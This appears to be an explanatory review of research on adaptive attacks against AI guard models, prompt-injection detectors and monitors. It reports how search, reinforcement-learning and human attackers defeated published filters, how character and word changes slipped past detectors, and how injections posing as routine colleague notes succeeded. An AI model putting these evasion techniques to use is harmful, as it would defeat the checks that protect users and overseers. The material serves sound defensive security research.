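# Adaptive Automated Attacks on AI Guard Models and Monitors

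## What guard models and monitors do, and what makes an attack adaptive

Guard models and monitors are AI systems that check other AI systems. Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network. This training does not reliably stop people who try to get around it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason Google DeepMind also puts separate checks around its models.

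A guard model is a separate AI model that labels a user's input or a model's output as allowed or not allowed. A prompt-injection detector is a guard model that looks for instructions hidden in documents, web pages or tool results. A monitor reviews the actions or written reasoning of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by running code, browsing or using other tools) and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. All of these are machine-learning models, so they make mistakes that an attacker can search for. How well they resist attack depends heavily on whether the attacker can adapt to them.

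### One request through a guarded system

A user asks an office assistant with access to their mailbox and the web to read a supplier's web page and draft an answer to the supplier's last message. A guard model reads the request before the main model does. It should flag a request for working malware, in which case the system would return a stock refusal. This request passes, and the main model opens the web page. Whoever wrote the page may have planted instructions in it for the assistant, so a prompt-injection detector checks the text before the main model reads it. The main model then writes its draft, and a guard model checks the output. Some output guards wait for the full answer, while others score it as it appears and can stop it halfway.

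By now the assistant has also opened a page, searched a mailbox and saved a file. A monitor reviews the record of these actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the monitor is now commonly a language model, which reads the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. The *Technical primer* (2026) from their employer, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what overseers need to detect: plain mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. A monitor therefore has to judge the agent's own conduct, whereas a guard mostly judges what a user is asking for.

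Some monitors block an action before it happens, while others work afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use monitors to read the transcripts of agents that do internal work, and human reviewers then judge what the monitors flagged. Guards can also run late. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company sometimes runs its slower safety model in the background so that users do not have to wait, and steps in later if the model finds a problem.

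### How developers build the checks

The oldest kind still in wide use is the small fine-tuned classifier. Developers collect thousands of examples, label each one safe or unsafe, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The written policy is not part of the model's input, so developers have to retrain the model on new examples when the policy changes. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers for Polish, describes several of the best-known guards. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and covers 14 categories of hazard. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Prompt-injection detectors can be smaller still. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined four of them. Three were versions of BERT, a compact language model from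 the late 2010s, which their developers had trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

A developer can instead give a language model the written policy and ask it whether a piece of content complies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, reasons about how a policy applies to the content and then returns a label. The developer can change the guard's behaviour just by editing the policy. However, safety reasoning can use a lot of computing power, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches before October 2025. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate.

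Activation probes take a different route and do not read the text at all. As a language model processes a passage, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. In the simplest version it multiplies the activations *x* of each token by a learned set of weights *w* and averages the results over all *n* tokens:

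score = (1/*n*) · Σ *w*·*x*

A probe adds very little computation because the main model has already computed the activations it reads. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters, built at the company Reflection AI. It updates its score at every token and keeps a running memory of the earlier conversation. In a test with 64 simultaneous users and one extra processor for the probe, it slowed the main model's output by 0.6%. However, Kramár and colleagues found that a probe trained on short inputs often fails on long ones.

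Developers also combine these kinds. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe classifies the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. The language model handled fewer than 10% of the inputs, yet the pair missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. OpenAI similarly uses a fast classifier to pick out content about biology and self-harm, which the slower reasoning model then reviews.

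### The score and the threshold

A classifier or a probe usually produces a score, often between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores above it. A language model prompted with a policy may give only a verdict, in which case the wording of the prompt largely determines how readily it flags an input. Harmless requests can resemble harmful ones, as when someone who tests a company's defences for a living asks many of the questions that a burglar would ask. The scores of harmful and harmless requests therefore overlap, and any threshold will miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones.

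A guard's bypass rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input reduces the bypass rate but raises the false positive rate.

Lowering a guard's threshold to catch more harmful requests can sharply increase the number of harmless requests it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million requests in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a high threshold, the guard catches 70% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. At a low threshold, it catches 95% and wrongly flags 2%.

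| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 700 | 950 |
| Harmful requests let through | 300 | 50 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 999 | 19,980 |
| Share of all flags that are correct | 41% | 5% |

The lower threshold stops 250 more harmful requests but also interrupts almost 19,000 more harmless ones, about 76 for each additional harmful request stopped. Even a 2% false positive rate, applied to 999,000 harmless requests, means that 19 out of 20 flags a human reviewer checks will be false alarms. A single accuracy figure is also of little use here, because a guard that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

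A catch rate is therefore meaningful only alongside a false positive rate. Alfano and colleagues report that, with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts, their probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. They chose difficult harmless transcripts to set the threshold, so the 5% does not predict the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, where most requests look nothing like an attack.

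The example assumes that the 1,000 harmful requests don't change. A real attacker whose request is blocked can reword it and try again, and only needs to get the score below the threshold.

### Who attacks, and what they can see

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and looks for an input that gets the model to give help it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden questions, so it is far more valuable to an attacker than one that yields a single answer. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else plants instructions in material that the user's assistant will read, for example to steal data or to have the assistant send an email or delete a file. Guards against jailbreaks can look for a dangerous subject, but a prompt-injection detector often has none to look for, because "delete this file" is an ordinary instruction when it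 comes from the right person.

An attack that gets past the guard can still fail, because the main model may refuse or the rewording that fooled the guard may have made the request useless. Researchers therefore also report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get past both the guard and the main model and achieve their final goal. An attack success rate of 60% is usually worse for the defender than a bypass rate of 60%.

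How quickly an attacker can improve depends on what comes back from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- With white-box access the attacker sees the guard's internals and can calculate which changes to the input would lower the score. Anyone who downloads an openly published guard has this.
- With score access the attacker sees the confidence score after each attempt, so even a failed attempt shows whether the last change helped.
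- With decision-only access the attacker learns only whether the guard blocked the input. Most users of a commercial service are in this position.

The query budget is the number of times the attacker may try an input on the defence. It matters most when the attacker sees only the defence's decisions, because each attempt then gives little information. An attacker with a small budget can develop an attack on a similar system they run themselves, then use it on the real one. Researchers call it transfer when the attack also works there.

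Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken rather than how hard it is to break. Security researchers have long assumed that attackers have this much power. Nasr and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that a defence that can be broken with a few days of computing is far less secure than a good cipher. An operator deciding what to deploy will still want to know how much computing power an attack takes.

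### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test runs a defence against a fixed list of attacks collected before the tester examined that defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack for the particular defence under test. Either a person or a program can make the adjustments. Automated red-teaming is the use of software or AI models to search for attacks in order to test a defence. Automation alone does not make a test adaptive. A search program written for one defence and run unchanged on another may miss the second defence's weak point.

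A test can be adaptive against one part of a system but static against another, which makes it easy to mislabel. Alfano and colleagues took attacks that the security company Gray Swan had adapted to Reflection AI's main model and replayed them with the probe in place. They estimated that the attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had no chance to react to the probe, so the test was static against it, and 0.56% is best read as a lower bound on the success rate a determined attacker would achieve.

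The insistence on adaptive testing comes from research on image classifiers. In the 2010s, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give an image a different label. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The standard way to make one is to calculate the gradient, which measures how the classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel, then adjust the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and repeat. Attempts to build classifiers that labelled these images correctly kept failing, so several groups built detectors to spot the altered images instead. These detectors were close forerunners of today's guard models.

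Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detectors of images altered to fool a classifier. One detector had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that still took no account of the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack against this detector. They combined the classifier and detector into a single function, with "altered image" as an extra label, and searched for images that would get a wrong label other than "altered image". The detector failed completely. Of the ten, the detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst, which is a worrying precedent for guard models.

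Another detector in the same study shows how easily a tester can stop too soon. It switched off random parts of the classifier and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Carlini and Wagner's first attack tailored to this detector left 60% of the altered images detected. They then realised they had chosen a poor objective for their search, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. The images needed larger changes than before, and they considered this the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

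A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven appeared strong because they happened to make the gradient useless, for example by adding a step that has no well-defined gradient. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the attacker's program could no longer find them. When the researchers replaced that step with a smooth approximation, or repaired the search in another way, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. A classifier whose developers had generated fresh attacks throughout its training still labelled 47% of the images correctly under attack. The researchers also noted that all such testing is hard because a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

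Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that almost no defences faced adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They still circumvented thirteen recent defences, although the developers of almost all of these had run their own adaptive tests. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking what would break theirs. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because somebody has to study each defence, guess where it is weak, and revise the guess when the attack fails.

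Language model researchers then largely dropped the habit. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that most new defences had been tested only against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose search programs with small budgets. They judged this practice worse than that of image research a decade earlier. One reason is that text is harder to search than pixels. One well-known gradient method needs 256,000 queries to optimise 20 added tokens, and human experts routinely did better by trial and error.

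## Twelve published defences retested with adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues also ran the kind of test they had found missing, attacking twelve published defences for language models with methods that adjust to each defence's responses. Most had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. In their October 2025 preprint, they report success rates above 90% against most of the twelve. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several smaller organisations, and one of the defences they broke was a commercial Google product. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer-security conference, in August 2026.

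Ten of the defences target prompt injection and two target jailbreaks. Six of the twelve are detectors, and the other six change the main model's prompt or training.

Most of the tests ran in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles email, calendars, chat channels and travel bookings. Each scenario pairs a user's request with something an attacker wants the agent to do, such as sending an email to a particular address. The attacker can plant text in material the agent will read. AgentDojo's stock attack is a fixed template that developers commonly use to test their defences. The researchers chose 80 scenarios and counted an attack as successful when the agent carried out the attacker's task, so the results are attack success rates, not bypass rates.

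### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study repeats the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how well each one does against the defence, selects the most promising, and updates how it produces the next batch. The four versions of this loop differ in what feedback they need and in who or what writes the candidates.

Gradient attacks need white-box access, or at least some of the gradients. They work as they do on images, but swap tokens instead of adjusting pixels. The ideal change usually falls between two real tokens, and rounding to the nearest one can undo the gain. The researchers call these attacks brittle and used them on only one defence.

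The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks by trial and error. The researchers gave the model the section of each defence's paper that explains the method. In each session, the model had five rounds to attack the defended system. After each attempt, it received the system's response and a score, and analysed what had gone wrong before trying again. The model ran 32 sessions for each case, and training reinforced its behaviour in the sessions that scored better than the others. It had no safety training, so it did not refuse to write attacks.

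This method can in principle run on the target's outputs alone, but the researchers wrote a separate scoring rule for each defence, and the rules used the probabilities the target model assigned to particular words. Customers of commercial services often can't see those probabilities.

The search attack improves the examples given to the attacking model without changing the model itself. A program keeps a database of earlier attempts and prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro with some of them, along with their results, to write eight new ones. Another language model grades each outcome from 1 to 10. With only a record of success or failure, the search could not distinguish near misses from other failures and would turn into random guessing. The database also keeps good attempts of different lengths and styles so that the search does not narrow to one idea too early. Each scenario had a limit of 800 queries.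 Against the filters, the program received the detector's verdict and confidence score, so this was a test with score access.

People can run the loop too. The researchers organised a contest for human attackers, and they consider skilled humans the most effective. They describe the reinforcement-learning and search attacks as promising but less reliable than the standard attacks on image classifiers, so a defence that survives these automated attacks may still be weak. An automated attack can also raise its score without succeeding. Against one defence, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times because the target would then tend to echo it. AI judges that grade attacks also make mistakes.

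The search attack partly contradicts Tramèr and colleagues, who had ruled out automating adaptive attacks. The researchers ran it with the same settings against every AgentDojo defence. A language model can now do some of the work that used to need an expert, such as reading a failed attempt and guessing what to change. But people still had to design the scoring rules for the reinforcement-learning attack, and human attackers did better than the search program in the contest.

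### Four filters

The four filters were the Protect AI detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are the small BERT-based classifiers described earlier, and anyone can download them. Google keeps the design of Model Armor private. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

| Filter | Success of stock attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
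|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The researchers measured the stock-attack figures themselves rather than taking them from the developers' original reports. The paper's summary chart, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes in *New prompt injection papers*, shows a stock-attack figure of 0% for Model Armor, but the detailed table gives 28%.

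Without any filter, the search found a working attack in every scenario. Protect AI and Model Armor therefore protected the agent in about one scenario in ten, and PromptGuard in about one in seventeen. The filters also raised the median number of queries the attacker needed from 13 to between 21 and 46. These medians slightly understate the extra effort because they leave out the scenarios where the search never succeeded.

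PIGuard resisted the attacks best, stopping every stock attack and cutting the success rate of the adaptive search to 71%. Its developers wanted to fix a fault in earlier filters, which often flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024), the preprint that first described the model, reports that it significantly outperformed existing filters in accuracy and robustness and reduced these false alarms. Yet in AgentDojo, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

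Some of PIGuard's resistance may therefore come from blocking too much, since an agent that can't read its mail can't follow instructions hidden in it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small gains if operators tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate. With PromptGuard, by contrast, the agent remained almost as useful as before but gained very little protection. *Gandalf the Red*, which collected attacks through an online game, argues more generally that tests of defences often ignore how much the defences hinder legitimate users.

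The choice of agent matters as much as the choice of filter. When GPT-5 Mini replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stock attack never worked, with or without a filter, so any filter would have scored perfectly on that test, even one that did nothing. The adaptive search still succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no filter, 75% with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. It succeeded in 81% with Protect AI, but the researchers used a slightly different set of scenarios for that filter, so the higher figure does not mean it made the agent easier to attack. In some of the scenarios left out, Protect AI had misclassified the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it, which made the theft impossible.

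Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a routine office procedure or a note from a colleague, with no openly malicious wording and no visible attempt to override the user. A filter that sees only this text cannot check whether the company really has such a procedure, and lowering the filter's threshold would also flag the many real notes that look just like these attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that existing defences recognise particular attack patterns but do not judge whether an embedded instruction is related to the user's task.

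### Two detectors that rely on a secret

Data Sentinel and MELON each run a hidden test to see whether a text changes a model's behaviour, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Both work best if the attacker does not know what the test is.

Data Sentinel gives a language model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead, and Data Sentinel raises an alarm. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trained this model by alternately searching for injections that would evade detection and adjusting the model to catch them. They reported that Data Sentinel "effectively detects both existing and adaptive prompt injection attacks" and missed almost no attacks.

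Data Sentinel had already passed its developers' own adaptive test, so its failure is more telling than that of a filter tested only on old attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack got past it in every case. The researchers followed the original test, in which the main model has one task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and the attacker tries to make it do another, such as sorting spam. The attacking model found a way to present the second task as part of the first, so the detector did not flag a change of purpose. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it did with no defence. The 80% shown for Data Sentinel in the summary chart is this accuracy, not the share of attacks that got past the detector.

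For the first part of its training, the attacking model scored near the bottom on almost every attempt. Then it found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them. Data Sentinel would have appeared secure if the test had stopped early. The attack had an advantage that outsiders would lack, because its score included the probability the detector assigned to its own secret key.

MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise whatever the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON raises an alarm, because the instruction probably came from the tool results and not from the user. For example, an agent that is only summarising should not need to send an email.

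The stock attack never beat MELON when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the agent, but the adaptive search succeeded in 89% of scenarios. The researchers also tested how much keeping MELON's design secret would help, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent. Without any information about MELON, the search program reached a 76% success rate because it happened to find text that took effect in the normal run but not in the summary run. When the researchers added a description of how MELON works, the program quickly learned to generate such text by design, and its success rate rose to 95%. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but the attack still usually succeeded. Cryptographers generally assume that an opponent knows how a system works and lacks only the key, a rule that goes back to an 1883 essay by Auguste Kerckhoffs. MELON's developers had published its design in a paper,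 so a real attacker could read it too.

### Six defences built into the prompt or the model

The defences without a detector did no better. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the stock attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 21% against prompt sandwiching, while the adaptive search succeeded 99% and 95% of the time. Attack success rose from 0% to 99% against RPO, which adds optimised protective text to the prompt, and from 8% to 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing when it starts to produce harmful content. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to ignore instructions that arrive inside data. A weaker attack succeeded against StruQ 62% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning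 attack succeeded every time. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's stock attack, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of the trained defences to training on fixed or weak attacks instead of strong new ones generated throughout training.

### The contest between people and the search program

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They typed their planted text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, and learned at the end whether the attack had succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names and did not say whether a defence was in place. Shorter successful entries scored more points, so participants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked. According to the paper, participants beat all 40 challenges.

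Most submissions failed. Against MELON with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, only 0.4% succeeded, compared with 11.1% for the same task without MELON. But against PromptGuard with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 23.8% succeeded, compared with 9.3% without the filter. A filter that only blocks text can hardly make an attack easier, so the difference more likely reflects who entered each challenge and how much practice they had had. The researchers warn that inexperienced or repetitive entries distort these rates. The share of successful submissions is therefore a poor measure of a defence, and it is more useful to know whether any submission succeeded.

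By that measure, people beat the search program. Both attacked the same 29 scenarios, which covered several defences and models. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within its 800 queries. People as a group also needed fewer queries.

But the comparison favours the crowd, because up to about 500 people could each try a scenario independently, and a single success counted for all of them. The search program had one run per scenario, and its results varied so much between runs that several fresh starts would probably have raised its score. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than it. So in 2025, a search program built on Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched one dedicated contestant but not a crowd. Language models have improved a great deal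 since.

### How far the results reach

The researchers set no limit in principle on the attacker's computing power, but the search attack needed few attempts. Across combinations of defence and agent, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. An attacker with a modest budget could afford that many queries, but would also have to pay for a strong language model to write the candidates and another to grade them.

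The attacks' reliance on feedback is a more serious limitation. Someone who plants instructions on a web page will rarely see the detector's confidence score, and may never find out whether an agent read the page. An attack developed on a private copy of a public filter must still work on an agent whose model and instructions may differ. The contest partly answers this objection because participants succeeded without seeing detector scores. However, they could see the agent's reasoning, which a real attacker usually cannot.

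The researchers also chose the type of attack to suit each defence, and say the resulting figures are not comparable across defences. The 100% for Circuit Breakers comes from reinforcement learning on harmful requests, and the 71% for PIGuard from a search for injections in a simulated office. The researchers tested the four filters with the same search on nearly the same scenarios, so comparing those is more reasonable, provided the reader also considers how many ordinary tasks each filter blocked.

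Nasr and colleagues reply that a security claim has to hold against the strongest attacker, so it does not matter how they chose the method that refuted it. This is a good answer to developers who reported near-zero success rates as evidence of security, but it does not settle how much protection a filter adds against the attackers an operator is likely to face.

The choice of defences also limits how far the results apply to AI oversight in general. All six detectors look for prompt injections, so the study did not test a guard model that watches for dangerous subjects such as weapons. Three of the filters are very small by current standards. The researchers also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because planted text cannot change such a plan and the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks, since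 an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, 2026) examined a related approach, in which fixed rules outside the model control what the agent may do. Its results are consistent with the idea that such rules are harder for an adaptive attacker to beat than detectors, but do not establish it.

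Another team's work supports the main finding, at least for prompt injection. Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had tested eight defences and bypassed all of them, with success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, even though combining several of them did not stop the adaptive ones. Their results only partly support the claim about unsophisticated attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, PIGuard stopped all the stock attacks, which are among the least sophisticated, and Protect AI halved their success rate, but PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced it.

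The researchers also hope that harder tests will lead to reliable defences. Willison does not expect that soon, given how completely the twelve failed. He has long argued that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will find the remaining 1%. In the meantime he favours limiting what an agent can do. Under a rule that Meta proposed in October 2025, an agent working without human supervision should never have all three of the following: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world.

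## Publicly available guard models on familiar, new and optimised attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked only prompt-injection detectors. Developers can also download guard models that detect dangerous requests from companies such as Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba, or pay a cloud provider to run one. Researchers have tested both kinds of guard in increasingly demanding ways, using prompts the guards had probably never seen, known attacks with small changes to the text, and attacks optimised against the guard itself.

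### New prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections, including ordinary harmless conversations and jailbreaks that circulated in 2022 and 2023. The other 145 were new, and most of them avoided openly harmful wording and presented the request as academic research, a company's security test or fiction. Young ran each prompt through each guard once and did not reword prompts that failed, so the test was static even for the new prompts.

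The table shows the nine guards for which Young gives separate figures. The last two columns are estimates based on Young's totals.

| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
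| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B (Nvidia) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The estimates are needed because accuracy counts both the harmful prompts a guard flags and the harmless ones it lets through. Harmless prompts make up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one, so a guard that never flagged anything would score 31 points lower on the new set. The last two columns remove this effect by assuming that each guard handles harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

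Qwen3Guard's performance still drops after the correction. It caught about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only three in ten of the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its catch rate stayed at about one in five harmful prompts across both sets.

Results for two Granite Guardian models suggest that an operator should look at how many new harmful prompts a guard catches and how often it raises false alarms. Young instead recommends judging guards mainly by how little they lose on new prompts, and singles out Granite Guardian 3.2, which lost only 6.5 points, as the guard that coped best. That model had little accuracy to lose, because it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. The larger Granite Guardian 3.3 lost 38 points but still caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts, and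 it wrongly flagged only 12% of the harmless ones.

Overlap between the training data and the benchmark could cause a fall like Qwen3Guard's. The public jailbreaks had been online for years, so they could have been in the training data. A guard trained on a test prompt and its label could reproduce the label without having learned what makes the prompt harmful.

The overlap need not be exact. Many public jailbreaks use the same role-play opening and change only the question at the end. A guard trained on hundreds of these prompts can learn to flag the opening, and will then catch other prompts that use it. Developers may also compare several versions of a guard on public benchmarks and release the one that scores best. This favours guards suited to the style of those benchmarks, even if no test prompt enters the training data. A new prompt without the familiar wording is then much harder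 for the guard to detect.

Young says that the results cannot prove this explanation. The new prompts also disguise their requests, whereas the public prompts often state theirs bluntly. A cleaner test would add new prompts that are blunt. Memorisation would be the more likely cause of the fall if Qwen3Guard missed those, and the disguise would be if it caught them.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Young's harmful prompts include a question about how an organisation would detect a disinformation campaign and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. The annotators agreed closely, but a refund request falls outside a guard policy that covers violence, weapons and crime. Part of the fall therefore reflects disagreement about what a guard should block. The figures also have a margin of error of about eight points because there are only 145 new prompts.

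Two guards also failed at times by answering the prompt instead of labelling it. Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Young thinks this is probably because both started as general chat models and their safety training did not fully replace the old behaviour. Young warns that such a guard could itself produce harmful text. But in most systems users never see the guard's output, so the effect depends on what the system does when it receives no label. A system that treats a missing label as "safe" would let the prompt through.

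### Small changes to characters and words

An attacker may be able to get past a detector by making a small change to an old prompt. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks and sent them to six detectors. Five are free to download and return a confidence score. The sixth, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, is a commercial service that returns only a verdict.

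Hackett and colleagues used 12 kinds of character change, which alter the text's tokens but leave it more or less readable. They also used eight programs that swap or misspell words while roughly keeping the meaning. The table gives average bypass rates. They tested the second version of Protect AI's model only on injections and Nvidia's NeMo Guard only on jailbreaks.

| Detector | Injections, unchanged | Injections, characters changed | Injections, words changed | Jailbreaks, unchanged | Jailbreaks, characters changed | Jailbreaks, words changed |
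|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% | 10% | 60% | 13% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% | 1% | 51% | 24% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% | – | – | – |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 0.2% | 70% | 3% | 0% | 73% | 13% |
| Vijil | 1% | 88% | 15% | 0% | 92% | 36% |
| NeMo Guard (Nvidia) | – | – | – | 13% | 73% | 65% |

The bypass rates include prompts that the detector would have missed anyway, so they need to be compared with the rates for unchanged text. Azure Prompt Shield missed 41% of the unaltered injections, and the character changes raised that rate by 31 percentage points. The same changes had a larger effect on jailbreaks, raising the bypass rate from 10% to 60%.

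The detectors had different weaknesses, and one that resisted one attack method did not necessarily resist another. PromptGuard caught almost every unchanged prompt but missed about 70% after character changes. Word changes hardly affected its detection of injections, although Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search later succeeded against it in 94% of scenarios. The second version of Protect AI's detector resisted most character changes well but had little resistance to word changes.

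The averages also understate what an attacker could do, because a real attacker would use only the most effective change. One kind of character change got every prompt past every detector. Hackett and colleagues attribute such failures to differences in training, because the main model has often learned to read oddly written text that the detector has not.

These are bypass rates, not attack success rates. Hackett and colleagues checked whether altered prompts still worked on a language model, but they say this needs more rigorous measurement. An operator can undo some character changes by converting unusual characters to ordinary ones before the detector reads the text. Four of the five researchers work at Mindgard, an AI security company. They disclosed the results to the detectors' makers between February 2024 and April 2025, and the makers may have improved the detectors since then.

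The same study tested whether an open detector can guide an attack on a closed one. The word-changing programs rank the words in a prompt by their influence on the detector's decision, then alter the most influential ones. Ranking is easier with a confidence score, which Azure Prompt Shield does not provide. The researchers therefore ranked the words using the second version of Protect AI's detector and sent the altered prompts to Azure.

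The ranking borrowed from the open detector modestly improved attacks on the closed one. It helped seven of the eight programs on injections, and the average bypass rate rose from about 64% to 70%. On jailbreaks, the average rose from 13% to about 15%, or roughly one more prompt out of 78. Hackett and colleagues report the gains as relative improvements, and the largest, 33%, amounts to three extra jailbreaks.

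### Optimising an attack against the guard

Changing words to lower a confidence score is a simple kind of optimisation. An attacker with white-box access can optimise much more effectively. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such attacks on its own detector, LADE, and four existing guards.

LADE detects harmful requests from the probabilities that the main model assigns to each possible first token of its answer. It uses the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless requests, and blocks a request when the pattern of these probabilities is close to the patterns for known harmful requests.

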